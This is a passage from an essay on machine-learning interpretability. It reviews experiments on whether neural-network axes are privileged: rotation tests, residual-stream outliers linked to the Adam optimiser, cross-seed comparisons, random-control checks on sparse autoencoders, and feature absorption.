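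Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux tested this idea on real data in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). They compared neural networks with decision-tree methods on 45 tabular data sets, most of them with training samples of up to 10,000 rows, and the trees did better. They then randomly rotated the classification data sets with numerical columns, so that each new column was a mixture of all the old ones. After the rotation, the neural networks beat the trees. Only the ResNet's performance was unaffected, as one would expect of a rotation-invariant method.

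Removing the less important half of the columns before rotating reduced the damage from rotation. This fits Ng's account, in which the irrelevant inputs cause the damage. *TabPFN* (2022) repeated the rotation test with a transformer built for small tables. The transformer was less sensitive to rotation than boosted trees but still did better on the unrotated data.

Grinsztajn and colleagues call the original columns a natural basis. Their results are good evidence that the choice of axes can affect predictions about new cases, but people had chosen those columns because quantities such as age and weight had already proved useful. In Goodman's terms, the columns were entrenched before anyone trained a model on them, whereas the coordinates of an activation vector have no such history. The new cases also came from the same tables as the training data, so the test doesn't show that predictions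 based on the original columns would be more reliable on data from other sources.

### The assumption that the theorems leave open

Each positive theorem is conditional. If the world is sparse in the assumed way and the other conditions hold, the data fix the basis. Mathematics can prove this conditional, but not that the world is sparse in that way. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their argument is whether a true sparse process lies behind the data, and suggest that this is "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". According to Shi and colleagues, anyone who applies such a theorem to a real network must show that its assumptions hold for the activation vectors, or that small violations do no harm. Finding a latent with a recognisable label does not establish either.

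If networks trained on similar data recover the same factors, a neuron that represents one factor cleanly should have a close counterpart in other networks. Using a measure of how interpretable each neuron is, Zhou and Klindt found this tendency in all twelve comparisons among four image networks. It was weaker in language models and not statistically significant in recordings from two macaques. The tendency is indirect evidence for their theory, which predicts it, but networks could also share neurons because they share quirks of architecture or training.

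Interpreters can also check parts of the assumption directly. For example, they can measure how few latents are needed to rebuild an activation vector accurately, or test whether Dorrell's conditions hold. Dorrell found that real sparse autoencoders met these conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on more distant data. A dictionary can therefore be close to the best for one source of text but not for another.

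Sparsity in a sample also does not guarantee the right kind of sparsity outside it. The photographs in which every wolf stood in snow violate the requirement that no two features always occur together, but one cannot tell this from the photographs alone.

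## Experiments that rotate trained networks

Researchers can rotate a layer of a trained network and compare the new axes with the neurons to test whether any basis stands out. The two best-known early comparisons, from 2013 and 2017, reached opposite conclusions.

### The images that excite a random direction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked at what the images that excite a neuron most have in common, and then did the same for random directions. Given a unit vector $v$, they searched a set of images $I$ that the network had not seen in training for those with the highest scores:

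$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in I}\; v^\top h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector of the image $x$.

Szegedy and colleagues used a small network that recognises handwritten digits and AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The digit images that most activated one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those with the largest activations along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons. They concluded that the information lies in the activation space as a whole, and that the neurons' axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it.

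They judged coherence by eye, which makes it easy to accept loose labels. Two of their eight captions for the digits contain an "or". One neuron, for example, responded to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke. An interpreter who can freely add alternatives, as the definition of "grue" does, will find a label for almost any ten images.

Mixed directions can also produce coherent images without such stretching. Suppose every picture of a cat has the activation vector (1, 0) and every picture of a car has (0, 1). On a direction 30 degrees from the cat axis toward the car axis, cats score $\cos 30^\circ$, about 0.87, and cars score $\sin 30^\circ$, or 0.5. The highest-scoring images are all cats, so someone who looks only at those will label the direction "cat", although cars score more than half as high. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that inspecting images in this way does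 not explain how the layer behaves on other inputs.

### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of these labels mark the exact pixels that a thing occupies. The units in a convolutional layer repeat the same calculation at every position in the picture, so each unit produces a map of where it is active. Bau and colleagues compared these maps with the labels as follows:

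1. For each unit, find the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images.
2. Mark the regions where the unit exceeds this level.
3. For each of the 1,197 concepts, divide the area that the marked regions share with the concept by the area that either of them covers:
$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|},$$
where $M$ is the marked area and $L$ the labelled area.
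4. If the best concept scores above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The threshold of 0.04 is harder to meet for some concepts than for others. Suppose there are a million positions, so that a unit marks 5,000 of them, and that lamps cover 2,000. An overlap of 270 positions gives $270/(5000+2000-270)$, just above 0.04, so only about 5% of the marked area has to lie on lamps. Chance would put 10 positions there. If sky covers 100,000 positions, about 81% of the marked area has to lie on sky. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

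In "Network Dissection" (2017), Bau et al. tested two explanations for why some units match human concepts. Most directions in the activation space may match some concept, in which case the units are not special. Or training may settle on a special basis that aligns concepts with units. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, but the layer's discriminative power was unchanged because the rest of the network can undo the rotation.

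They also rotated the layer gradually. Any rotation $Q$ consists of turns in separate planes, and the fractional power $Q^\alpha$ multiplies the angle of each turn by $\alpha$, so $\alpha=0$ gives no rotation and $\alpha=1$ gives the full rotation. The number of matched concepts decreased as the rotation grew.

This is strong evidence against the first explanation, at least for this layer and this list of concepts. It doesn't show that the units are the best directions available. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16 in size, so Bau and colleagues were comparing single units with mixtures of nearly all the units. A mixture of three or four well-chosen units might match a concept better than any single unit does, and we would expect such cases under superposition. The count of distinct concepts also doesn't show whether the rotated directions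 matched nothing or whether many of them matched the same few concepts.

### Coherent images and a fixed vocabulary

The 2013 and 2017 results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the top images for a direction have anything in common, while Bau and colleagues checked whether a direction matches a concept in Broden, their predefined list. A direction that responds to loops at the lower left can pass the first test and fail the second, because Broden has no such concept.

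Every concept in Broden corresponds to an English word. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, excluding 29 they considered too general, such as "machine" for "car". In Goodman's terms, they tested directions against entrenched predicates, so a direction that tracked something real but unnamed would score badly. They acknowledged this limitation, as did Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) in a longer account of the same method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

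The list may still provide some evidence about projectibility, if people keep words partly because they have worked in past predictions. But the network was also trained on scene categories that people had chosen, and detecting lamps or beds helps tell those scenes apart. The network's agreement with English vocabulary therefore doesn't independently confirm that the vocabulary is good.

### Outliers in the residual stream

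The alignment in AlexNet is not very surprising, because its activation function treats each unit separately. A transformer's residual stream, by contrast, works equally well in any rotated basis, so a feature should contribute only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates. The outliers that QuaRot removes are therefore unexpected. Tim Dettmers found that in large models these outliers were up to 20 times larger than the values in any other coordinate.

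Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 reached extreme values in a typical layer. To avoid relying on a cutoff for "extreme", they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For an activation vector with $n$ coordinates that average about zero, it is

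$$\frac{\frac1n\sum_i h_i^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i h_i^2\right)^2}.$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of 1,280.

The coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a bell curve, and so do sums of several such directions. If the features lay in random directions, the kurtosis should therefore be about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activation vectors. A value above 3 shows that the stored axes are special, but they could still be special if the value were 3, because the features' strengths could happen to follow a bell curve.

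Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. The first was LayerNorm, the normalisation step between blocks, which depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a version that works the same way in every rotated basis and retrained the model. The model performed just as well, and its tails were at least as heavy as before.

Another possible explanation was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of a trained model. Its loss changed much less than loss varies between training runs with different random starting points.

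Precision might still have mattered during training, so they trained two further models with random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and reversed it when writing, so the layers shared one basis for their computations while the stream between them used another. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a basis. Both models performed about as well as the original.

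| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis where the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | far above 3 | far above 3 (same basis) |
| One rotation shared by all layers | about 3 | far above 3 |
| A separate rotation for each read and write | about 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

The outliers appeared in the basis that the layers' weights shared. When the layers shared no basis, the outliers nearly vanished and the model performed no worse. Elhage and colleagues took this as strong evidence against the precision hypothesis.

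### Adam and the stored axes

The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and a running average $v_i$ of its square, and changes the weight in proportion to $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$. Because of this division, the update depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1 on the first step. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so it moves both weights equally far, along (1, 1).

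Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient's coordinates to 7.14 and 7.00, and Adam again moves equally far along both axes. In the old coordinates that step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight does not move. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either basis.

Elhage and colleagues reached their conclusion about Adam by elimination and called it provisional. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making networks easier to quantize, reviews more direct evidence. Models trained with Adam soon exceeded 100 in excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), while models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) stayed much lower. In one comparison, researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with each algorithm. With SGD, excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. The SGD model reached the same loss, though it took about 16 times as many steps, so its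 lack of outliers wasn't due to learning less. Other researchers cited in *S2D* found fewer outliers after making Adam's step sizes less adaptive.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam with Muon, a newer algorithm that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on another. This fits the view that Adam causes outliers, but the models had already been trained once before fine-tuning, and their existing outliers may have arisen differently.

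The SGD result identifies the cause about as well as an experiment on one small model can. If two models predict text equally well and only one has outliers along its axes, the task does not require those axes. The axes are also not evidence of how the world divides up, since both models were trained on the same text. An outlier coordinate may still carry information. *S2D* distinguishes the main directions in a network's weight matrices, which it describes as meaningful, from their extreme sizes, which it attributes mostly to optimisation. Labelling the coordinate would require finding out what makes it vary.

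### Moving the favoured axes

A second way to test where favoured axes come from is to change the directions along which activation functions act. The experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* applied tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, along a chosen set of directions instead of the neurons' axes. One example had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

To find where the activation vectors cluster, the method sweeps a cone, the "spotlight", around the plane containing two of the chosen directions. The cone reaches about 26 degrees to each side of its centre. At each angle, the method records the share of activation vectors inside the cone. If the vectors cluster around the chosen directions, this share rises whenever the cone passes one of them.

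Before training, the share was very low at every angle. After training, it rose and fell in step with the chosen directions, and the activation vectors did not cluster around the standard axes. Training used ordinary gradient descent with momentum, so Adam could not have caused the clustering. No activation function came directly before the layer, so the clustering had to come from the learned weights.

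The networks were small autoencoders for digits and small photographs, and in many planes the activation vectors hardly clustered. But the experiment changed the cause and observed the effect, so it is better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished networks. Activation vectors tend to cluster around the standard axes because engineers usually apply the activation function along those axes.

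An activation function can suppress a small value on one of its axes without changing the others, so a network that puts a feature on one axis can reduce noise in that feature separately before passing it to later layers. This is a better reason to study the axes in such layers than Adam provides for those in the residual stream. However, an engineer can move the favoured directions by editing the activation function, without changing which properties the pictures have. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* therefore treats clustering across a whole data set as a hint that neurons represent concepts. Establishing that they do requires sorting the data into meaningful categories and checking each one. Some of the paper's additional tests found neurons that responded to single categories.

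### Reading concepts from signs

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) defend the standard basis of the residual stream more directly. They read concepts from the stored coordinates of language models without training a sparse autoencoder or searching for a rotation. They keep only the sign of each coordinate and treat a concept as a set of coordinates whose signs tend to agree.

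For example, they fed a model 50 animal words, one at a time, and compared the signs with those for the rest of its vocabulary. If a coordinate is positive for a share $p$ of the animal words and a share $q$ of the other words, its score is

$$\frac{1+|p-q|}{2}.$$

A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 40% of others scores 0.75, just enough to be included in the animal pattern. The model's pattern for a new word counts as "animal" to the extent that its signs match the animal pattern on the included coordinates.

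Nalagatla and colleagues applied this to 175 concepts in four models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The patterns separated a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary almost perfectly. With random weights, two models had no detectable concepts and a third had 11. In another test, they kept only the sign of each coordinate in the final activation vector. The word that the model originally ranked first stayed among its top five in 56% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. When they shuffled the signs among the coordinates, that share fell to zero.

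On four collections of documents, a classifier that used 50 sign patterns was about as accurate as one that used 50 sparse autoencoder latents (94.6% and 94.4%). When each classifier used only the single best pattern or latent, the one using the sign pattern was less accurate (83.7% and 89.1%). The sign patterns came from the model's output weights and required no training.

These results show that the standard basis is usable, but not that it is special, because the controls (random word sets, random weights and shuffled signs) all keep the same axes. None of them repeats the analysis after a random rotation, and there are mathematical reasons to expect the analysis would still work fairly well. If two activation vectors are at an angle $\theta$, a randomly chosen direction gives them different signs with probability $\theta/180^\circ$. Two vectors 30 degrees apart would therefore have the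 same sign in about 83% of the coordinates of a random basis, and two perpendicular vectors in half. Words with similar activation vectors will have similar sign patterns in almost any basis.

The same goes for replacing a vector with its signs. After a random rotation, the coordinates roughly follow a bell curve, and the vector of signs has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 ($\sqrt{2/\pi}$) with the vector it replaces. Outliers lower this figure, so signs in a random basis might preserve more of the vector than signs in the stored basis. QuaRot rotates before rounding for the same reason.

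Nalagatla and colleagues also argue that the coordinates can be read one at a time, because a small neural network given all of them detected concepts no better than logistic regression did. But logistic regression uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so its best accuracy is the same in every rotated basis.

The researchers built their patterns from isolated words, and the patterns carried over to some ambiguous words in sentences. The word "train" matched 93% of the vehicle pattern in a sentence about vehicles and 45% when it had another sense. Across these tests, the match was higher in the right context 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The test failed for "copper", which matched the metal pattern better when the sentence was not about the metal. The labels here describe patterns across many axes. When the researchers flipped signs inside a running model to suppress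 a concept, they saw an effect only after flipping about 200 to 500 coordinates together.

### Networks that start from different random weights

If the standard axes of the residual stream had stable meanings, two networks trained in the same way might share them. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70M, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. He also trained much smaller transformers to check sequences of brackets.

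McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one network and applied it to the activation vectors of another. He measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. From the third block of Pythia onwards, the average result was negative, so the autoencoder did worse than guessing. He then ran the same text through both networks and calculated the rotation that brought their activation vectors closest together:

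$$R=\arg\min_{O}\lVert A_2O-A_1\rVert ,$$

where $O$ is any orthogonal matrix and the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two networks' activation vectors. After this rotation, the first network's autoencoder rebuilt the second network's vectors with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

The rotation also looked random. The distance between $R$ and the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector in place, satisfies

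$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the cosines between each axis and its rotated image. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions these cosines nearly cancel out, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1024}=32$. McCann found an average of 31.99. The angles through which $R$ turns different planes also had the distribution one would expect of a random rotation.

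Neither measurement alone rules out a much simpler relation between the networks, in which the coordinates are only reordered. Shifting every coordinate one place, with the last moving to the front, also gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread angles, but it keeps the standard basis intact. McCann therefore looked for the reordering closest to $R$. Its distance from $R$ was 29.6, which corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.14 between paired axes. The best reordering for a random rotation would be about as close.

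This is compatible with the findings about Adam, because a few dozen outlier coordinates could line up with the axes in each network even if most of what the residual stream carries does not. If only ten of Pythia's 512 axes had exact counterparts, the distance to the best reordering would hardly change.

In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum report on the same experiments, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim of randomness in particular. One reason for caution is that the fit depends mainly on directions in which the activation vectors vary a lot. In directions where they vary little, noise largely determines $R$ and would make it look random.

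McCann's dictionary figures are also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained separate autoencoders on the Pythia networks and compared their directions without rotating them. In the middle layers, at least 99% of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. If the networks differed by a random rotation, the same feature should point in unrelated directions in the two networks. The best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. McCann's explanation is that the dictionaries align while the encoders read from rotated axes, but this does not explain why the dictionaries align. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the networks.

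High explained variance is also weak evidence of shared features. On the bracket networks, an autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same average and correlations between coordinates as real activation vectors. A stricter test is whether a latent fires on the same words in both networks. On Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's firing patterns in the two networks was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore recovers a substantial part of the relation between the networks but leaves much of it unexplained.

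McCann also compared early and late stages of one Pythia training run. The rotation between them was at a distance of 16.8 from the identity, so an axis and its rotated image still had an average cosine of about 0.72. This suggests that position in the stored basis means more within a run than between runs. However, he measured only one layer of one network and considers this his least certain result. He has not tested models with 10 billion or more parameters, and would consider his account refuted if fitting a rotation failed to improve transfer between two models of that size.

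A label such as "coordinate 212 represents animals" is unlikely to remain correct after the network is retrained from a new random start. Labels tied to the weights may be more likely to remain correct. In one set of bracket networks, McCann gave every network the same fixed output weights. A direction that controlled the networks' count of open brackets then worked in all of them without correction, because the shared weights kept that direction the same across networks.

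### From a favoured axis to a label

Strong alignment with the axes does not determine how a unit should be labeled. In the AlexNet layer with the 80% drop, people had found an interpretation for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, Bau and colleagues asked raters whether a given phrase described most of the image patches that excited the unit. The raters accepted 91% of the phrases that other people had written and 71% of the labels from Network Dissection. In the first layer, they accepted 82% and 37%. Network Dissection did worse there partly because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns.

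Some of the disagreements between people's labels and the program's matter for prediction. Zhou and colleagues show a unit that people labelled "windows" and the program labelled "chequered", and another that people labelled "horizontal lines" and the program labelled "crosswalk". Both labels for each unit fit many of the same images and describe the same axis, so we can't choose between them by measuring alignment. It would help to test the first unit on a chequered tablecloth and a window with a single pane, and the second on a ploughed field.

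## Sparse dictionaries tested against known answers and random controls

The theorems about sparsity assume that activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a fixed list. If this is roughly true of a language model, the directions a sparse autoencoder learns should rebuild the model's activation vectors more accurately than other sets of directions can when using the same number of directions per vector.

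### How well sparse sums fit

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders compress activation vectors more efficiently than principal components or random control bases with "matched second moments" do. The random directions come from a distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activation vectors, so they point most often where the vectors vary most. Greenspan and colleagues consider the better compression strong evidence that sparsity is a good statistical fit, but they don't name the study that found it.

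Two studies from 2023 come close to testing the claim, which concerns different directions for the same data. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* found that sparse sums of features fit the activation vectors of language models significantly better than they fit control data, but its controls were different data rather than different directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* did compare sparse autoencoders with principal and independent components, but on how easy they were to interpret. A principal component is active on everything to one side of a plane, while a latent is active on far fewer inputs. To make the comparison fairer, the study limited each input to as many active components as the autoencoder had active latents, which closed only a small part of the gap in interpretability.

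In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained dictionaries with random ones. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. With about 160 latents active per input, the explained variance was 0.85. It fell to 0.57 when they fixed the dictionary at random directions with matched covariance and trained only the rest of the autoencoder, and to 0.43 when the random directions were spread evenly over the sphere. Specifying which 160 of the 73,728 latents are active takes about 1,640 bits for all three dictionaries, so the trained one's higher explained variance means that it compresses better.

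In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with principal components. With 64 active latents, the autoencoders did better than both 64 fixed principal components and an adaptive baseline with 64 components. When Delisle and Tan set aside one dominant direction that is easy to reconstruct, the autoencoders still left 12% to 33% of the variance unexplained.

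The advantage over other methods may not require such large dictionaries. *ICA Lens* (2026) reports that independent component analysis, which finds a compact set of directions, is competitive with publicly released sparse autoencoders and takes less compute to fit. Language models' activation vectors therefore seem to have structure that variances and correlations don't capture. But a dictionary can fit the vectors well without containing the directions that the network uses.

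### Planted features

To test whether autoencoders find the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from directions they already knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1. In one version of the data, all directions appeared equally often. In the other, the most common appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, an uneven spread closer to what researchers see in language models.

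They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. The designs differ mainly in how they keep the latents sparse:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
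- Matryoshka arranges its latents in a hierarchy, from general to specific.

With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted features. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, although its explained variance was about 0.67. With realistic frequencies, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most frequent.

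The task was possible in principle, because random directions in 100 dimensions easily meet the spark condition for sums of 20. TopK's success when the frequencies were equal shows that training can find those directions.

A rough calculation explains how an autoencoder can rebuild these vectors from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes $0.34^2$, or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the direction closest to what remains, leaves about

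$$0.88^{20}\approx 0.08 .$$

Twenty well-chosen directions from a random dictionary could explain about 90% of the variance. A sparse autoencoder's one-step encoder cannot select directions that well, but explaining 71% of the variance does not require the right directions.

The planted features occurred independently, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger benchmark with correlated features and hierarchies, and found the same disconnect between reconstruction and latent quality. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench* with 100 active latents. TopK again did best, with an explained variance of 0.95 and an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between each true feature and the closest latent. BatchTopK's explained variance was almost as high, at 0.89, but its average similarity was only 0.49.

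In a real network, nobody knows how many features are active at once. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post on LessWrong, uses a toy model to show that an autoencoder learns wrong directions if researchers allow it too few or too many active latents. When they allow too few, an autoencoder whose latents each represent a single feature has higher reconstruction error than one whose latents mix several features, so a researcher who picks the autoencoder with the lowest error would pick one with mixed latents.

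### Random directions in a real model

There is no list of true features for a language model, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether dictionaries that had learned very little could pass these tests too. They made three kinds of control:

- The frozen decoder has fixed random directions but learns when each latent fires.
- The soft-frozen decoder also learns its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
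- The frozen encoder has random firing patterns, apart from a learned threshold, and learns its directions.

They measured explained variance and ran three other tests. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from the texts that activated it most. A second used the description to predict which of 100 new texts activated the latent, and the score was the share of correct predictions. For probing, they picked the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a language or a profession, and measured how accurately it classified texts. For editing, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score was the average of how often the intended fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same.

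These are the results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the controls match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single control achieved all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores, and the frozen decoder produced the probing score.

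The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given feature typically starts about 85 degrees away. Turning it 37 degrees toward the feature would leave it 48 degrees away, with a cosine similarity of 0.67. A latent that close could still respond strongly to the feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent being able to match a given feature exactly is practically zero.

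Their experiments with tighter limits are better evidence. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, directions can turn by at most 18 degrees, and the closest latent could reach a similarity of only about 0.39 with a given feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Good scores on these two tests are therefore weak evidence that individual directions are right.

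The editing test is also weak because an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. In a layer of Llama-3-8B, one control had an explained variance of 0 and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained autoencoder of the same design scored only 0.527.

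Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per test between trained and frozen dictionaries, over three layers in two models. The trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. But many of the differences were small, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that probing scores partly reflect the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, one is likely to correlate with almost any broad concept. They present their results as a criticism of the tests and recommend running the controls alongside any new design.

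They also observed that the directions of an ordinary autoencoder move little early in training. After a tenth of the training steps, most still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting directions, while explained variance had reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. This makes it more plausible that McCann's dictionaries for different networks resembled one another because they started from the same random directions.

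### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They kept the trained word embeddings in some of these versions and randomised them in others. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent embedding.

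A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each description to predict which words in a text activated the latent. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the control with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by such scores.

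The descriptions for the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still maps a given word to the same vector each time, and later layers preserve much of that information. A latent that fires only on the word "train" is correctly labeled "the word 'train'", and the label should hold for new texts. The interpretability test measures whether a label fits the latent's firing pattern, not whether the network learned anything in training that corresponds to the label.

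Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained and random networks by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents tended to fire on only one or a few words and did not become less specific in later layers. However, the spread was also high in the control with inconsistent embeddings, so this measure is not enough on its own.

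They suggest two explanations for the random networks' sparse structure. Text may already be sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity, or the network itself may add sparsity. They show with toy models that both are plausible. In either case, finding sparse, interpretable latents is weak evidence that training produced those features.

### How sparsity produces a gerrymandered latent

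The failures described so far could come from poor training or weak tests. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that occurs because the autoencoder does what its objective rewards. It affects any feature that always occurs with a more general one. For example, the feature "is the word 'short'" always occurs with the feature "starts with S".

Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for "short", each with a strength of 1. The obvious dictionary has a latent for each direction, and both fire on the word "short". The autoencoder can instead learn a "short" latent whose direction includes the "starts with S" direction, so that the "starts with S" latent does not fire on that word. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector perfectly. Chanin and colleagues call the second solution feature absorption.

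In their toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With the labels from the example, the number of active latents is:

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S, but is not "short" | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Anything else | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

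Absorption therefore saves one active latent every time "short" occurs. Chanin and colleagues prove the same for the penalty on the latents' sizes. They write $\delta$ for the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full, and find an average penalty of

$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{general}},$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $p_{\text{general}}$ the share with only the general one. Here this is $0.05(2-\delta)+0.20$, which again falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

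The proof allows the absorbing latent's vector to be longer than one. If the length is fixed at one, the latent fires at strength 1.41, as in the base64 example, and the average penalty under full absorption is about 0.27, still lower than 0.30.

As expected, the toy autoencoder learned one latent for each of the four planted features when they occurred independently, and it learned the absorbing solution when one feature occurred only together with another. When the pair occurred together only 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. BatchTopK, which has no penalty on activation size, showed the same pattern.

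An interpreter who looks at the inputs that activate the general latent will see only words that start with S and will label it "starts with S". The latent actually follows the rule "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". Like "grue", this rule agrees with the simple one on every case the interpreter has looked at. Chanin and colleagues call such latents "gerrymandered". The simple rule is better entrenched, but sparsity favours the one with the exception.

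The error is in when the latent fires, not in its direction. In the toy experiment, the general latent's direction matched the planted feature perfectly, so "short" would correctly score 1 on it. But the encoder had learned to subtract the specific feature when computing whether the latent fires. A label can therefore describe the latent's direction correctly and still be wrong about when the latent fires.

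### Absorption in language models

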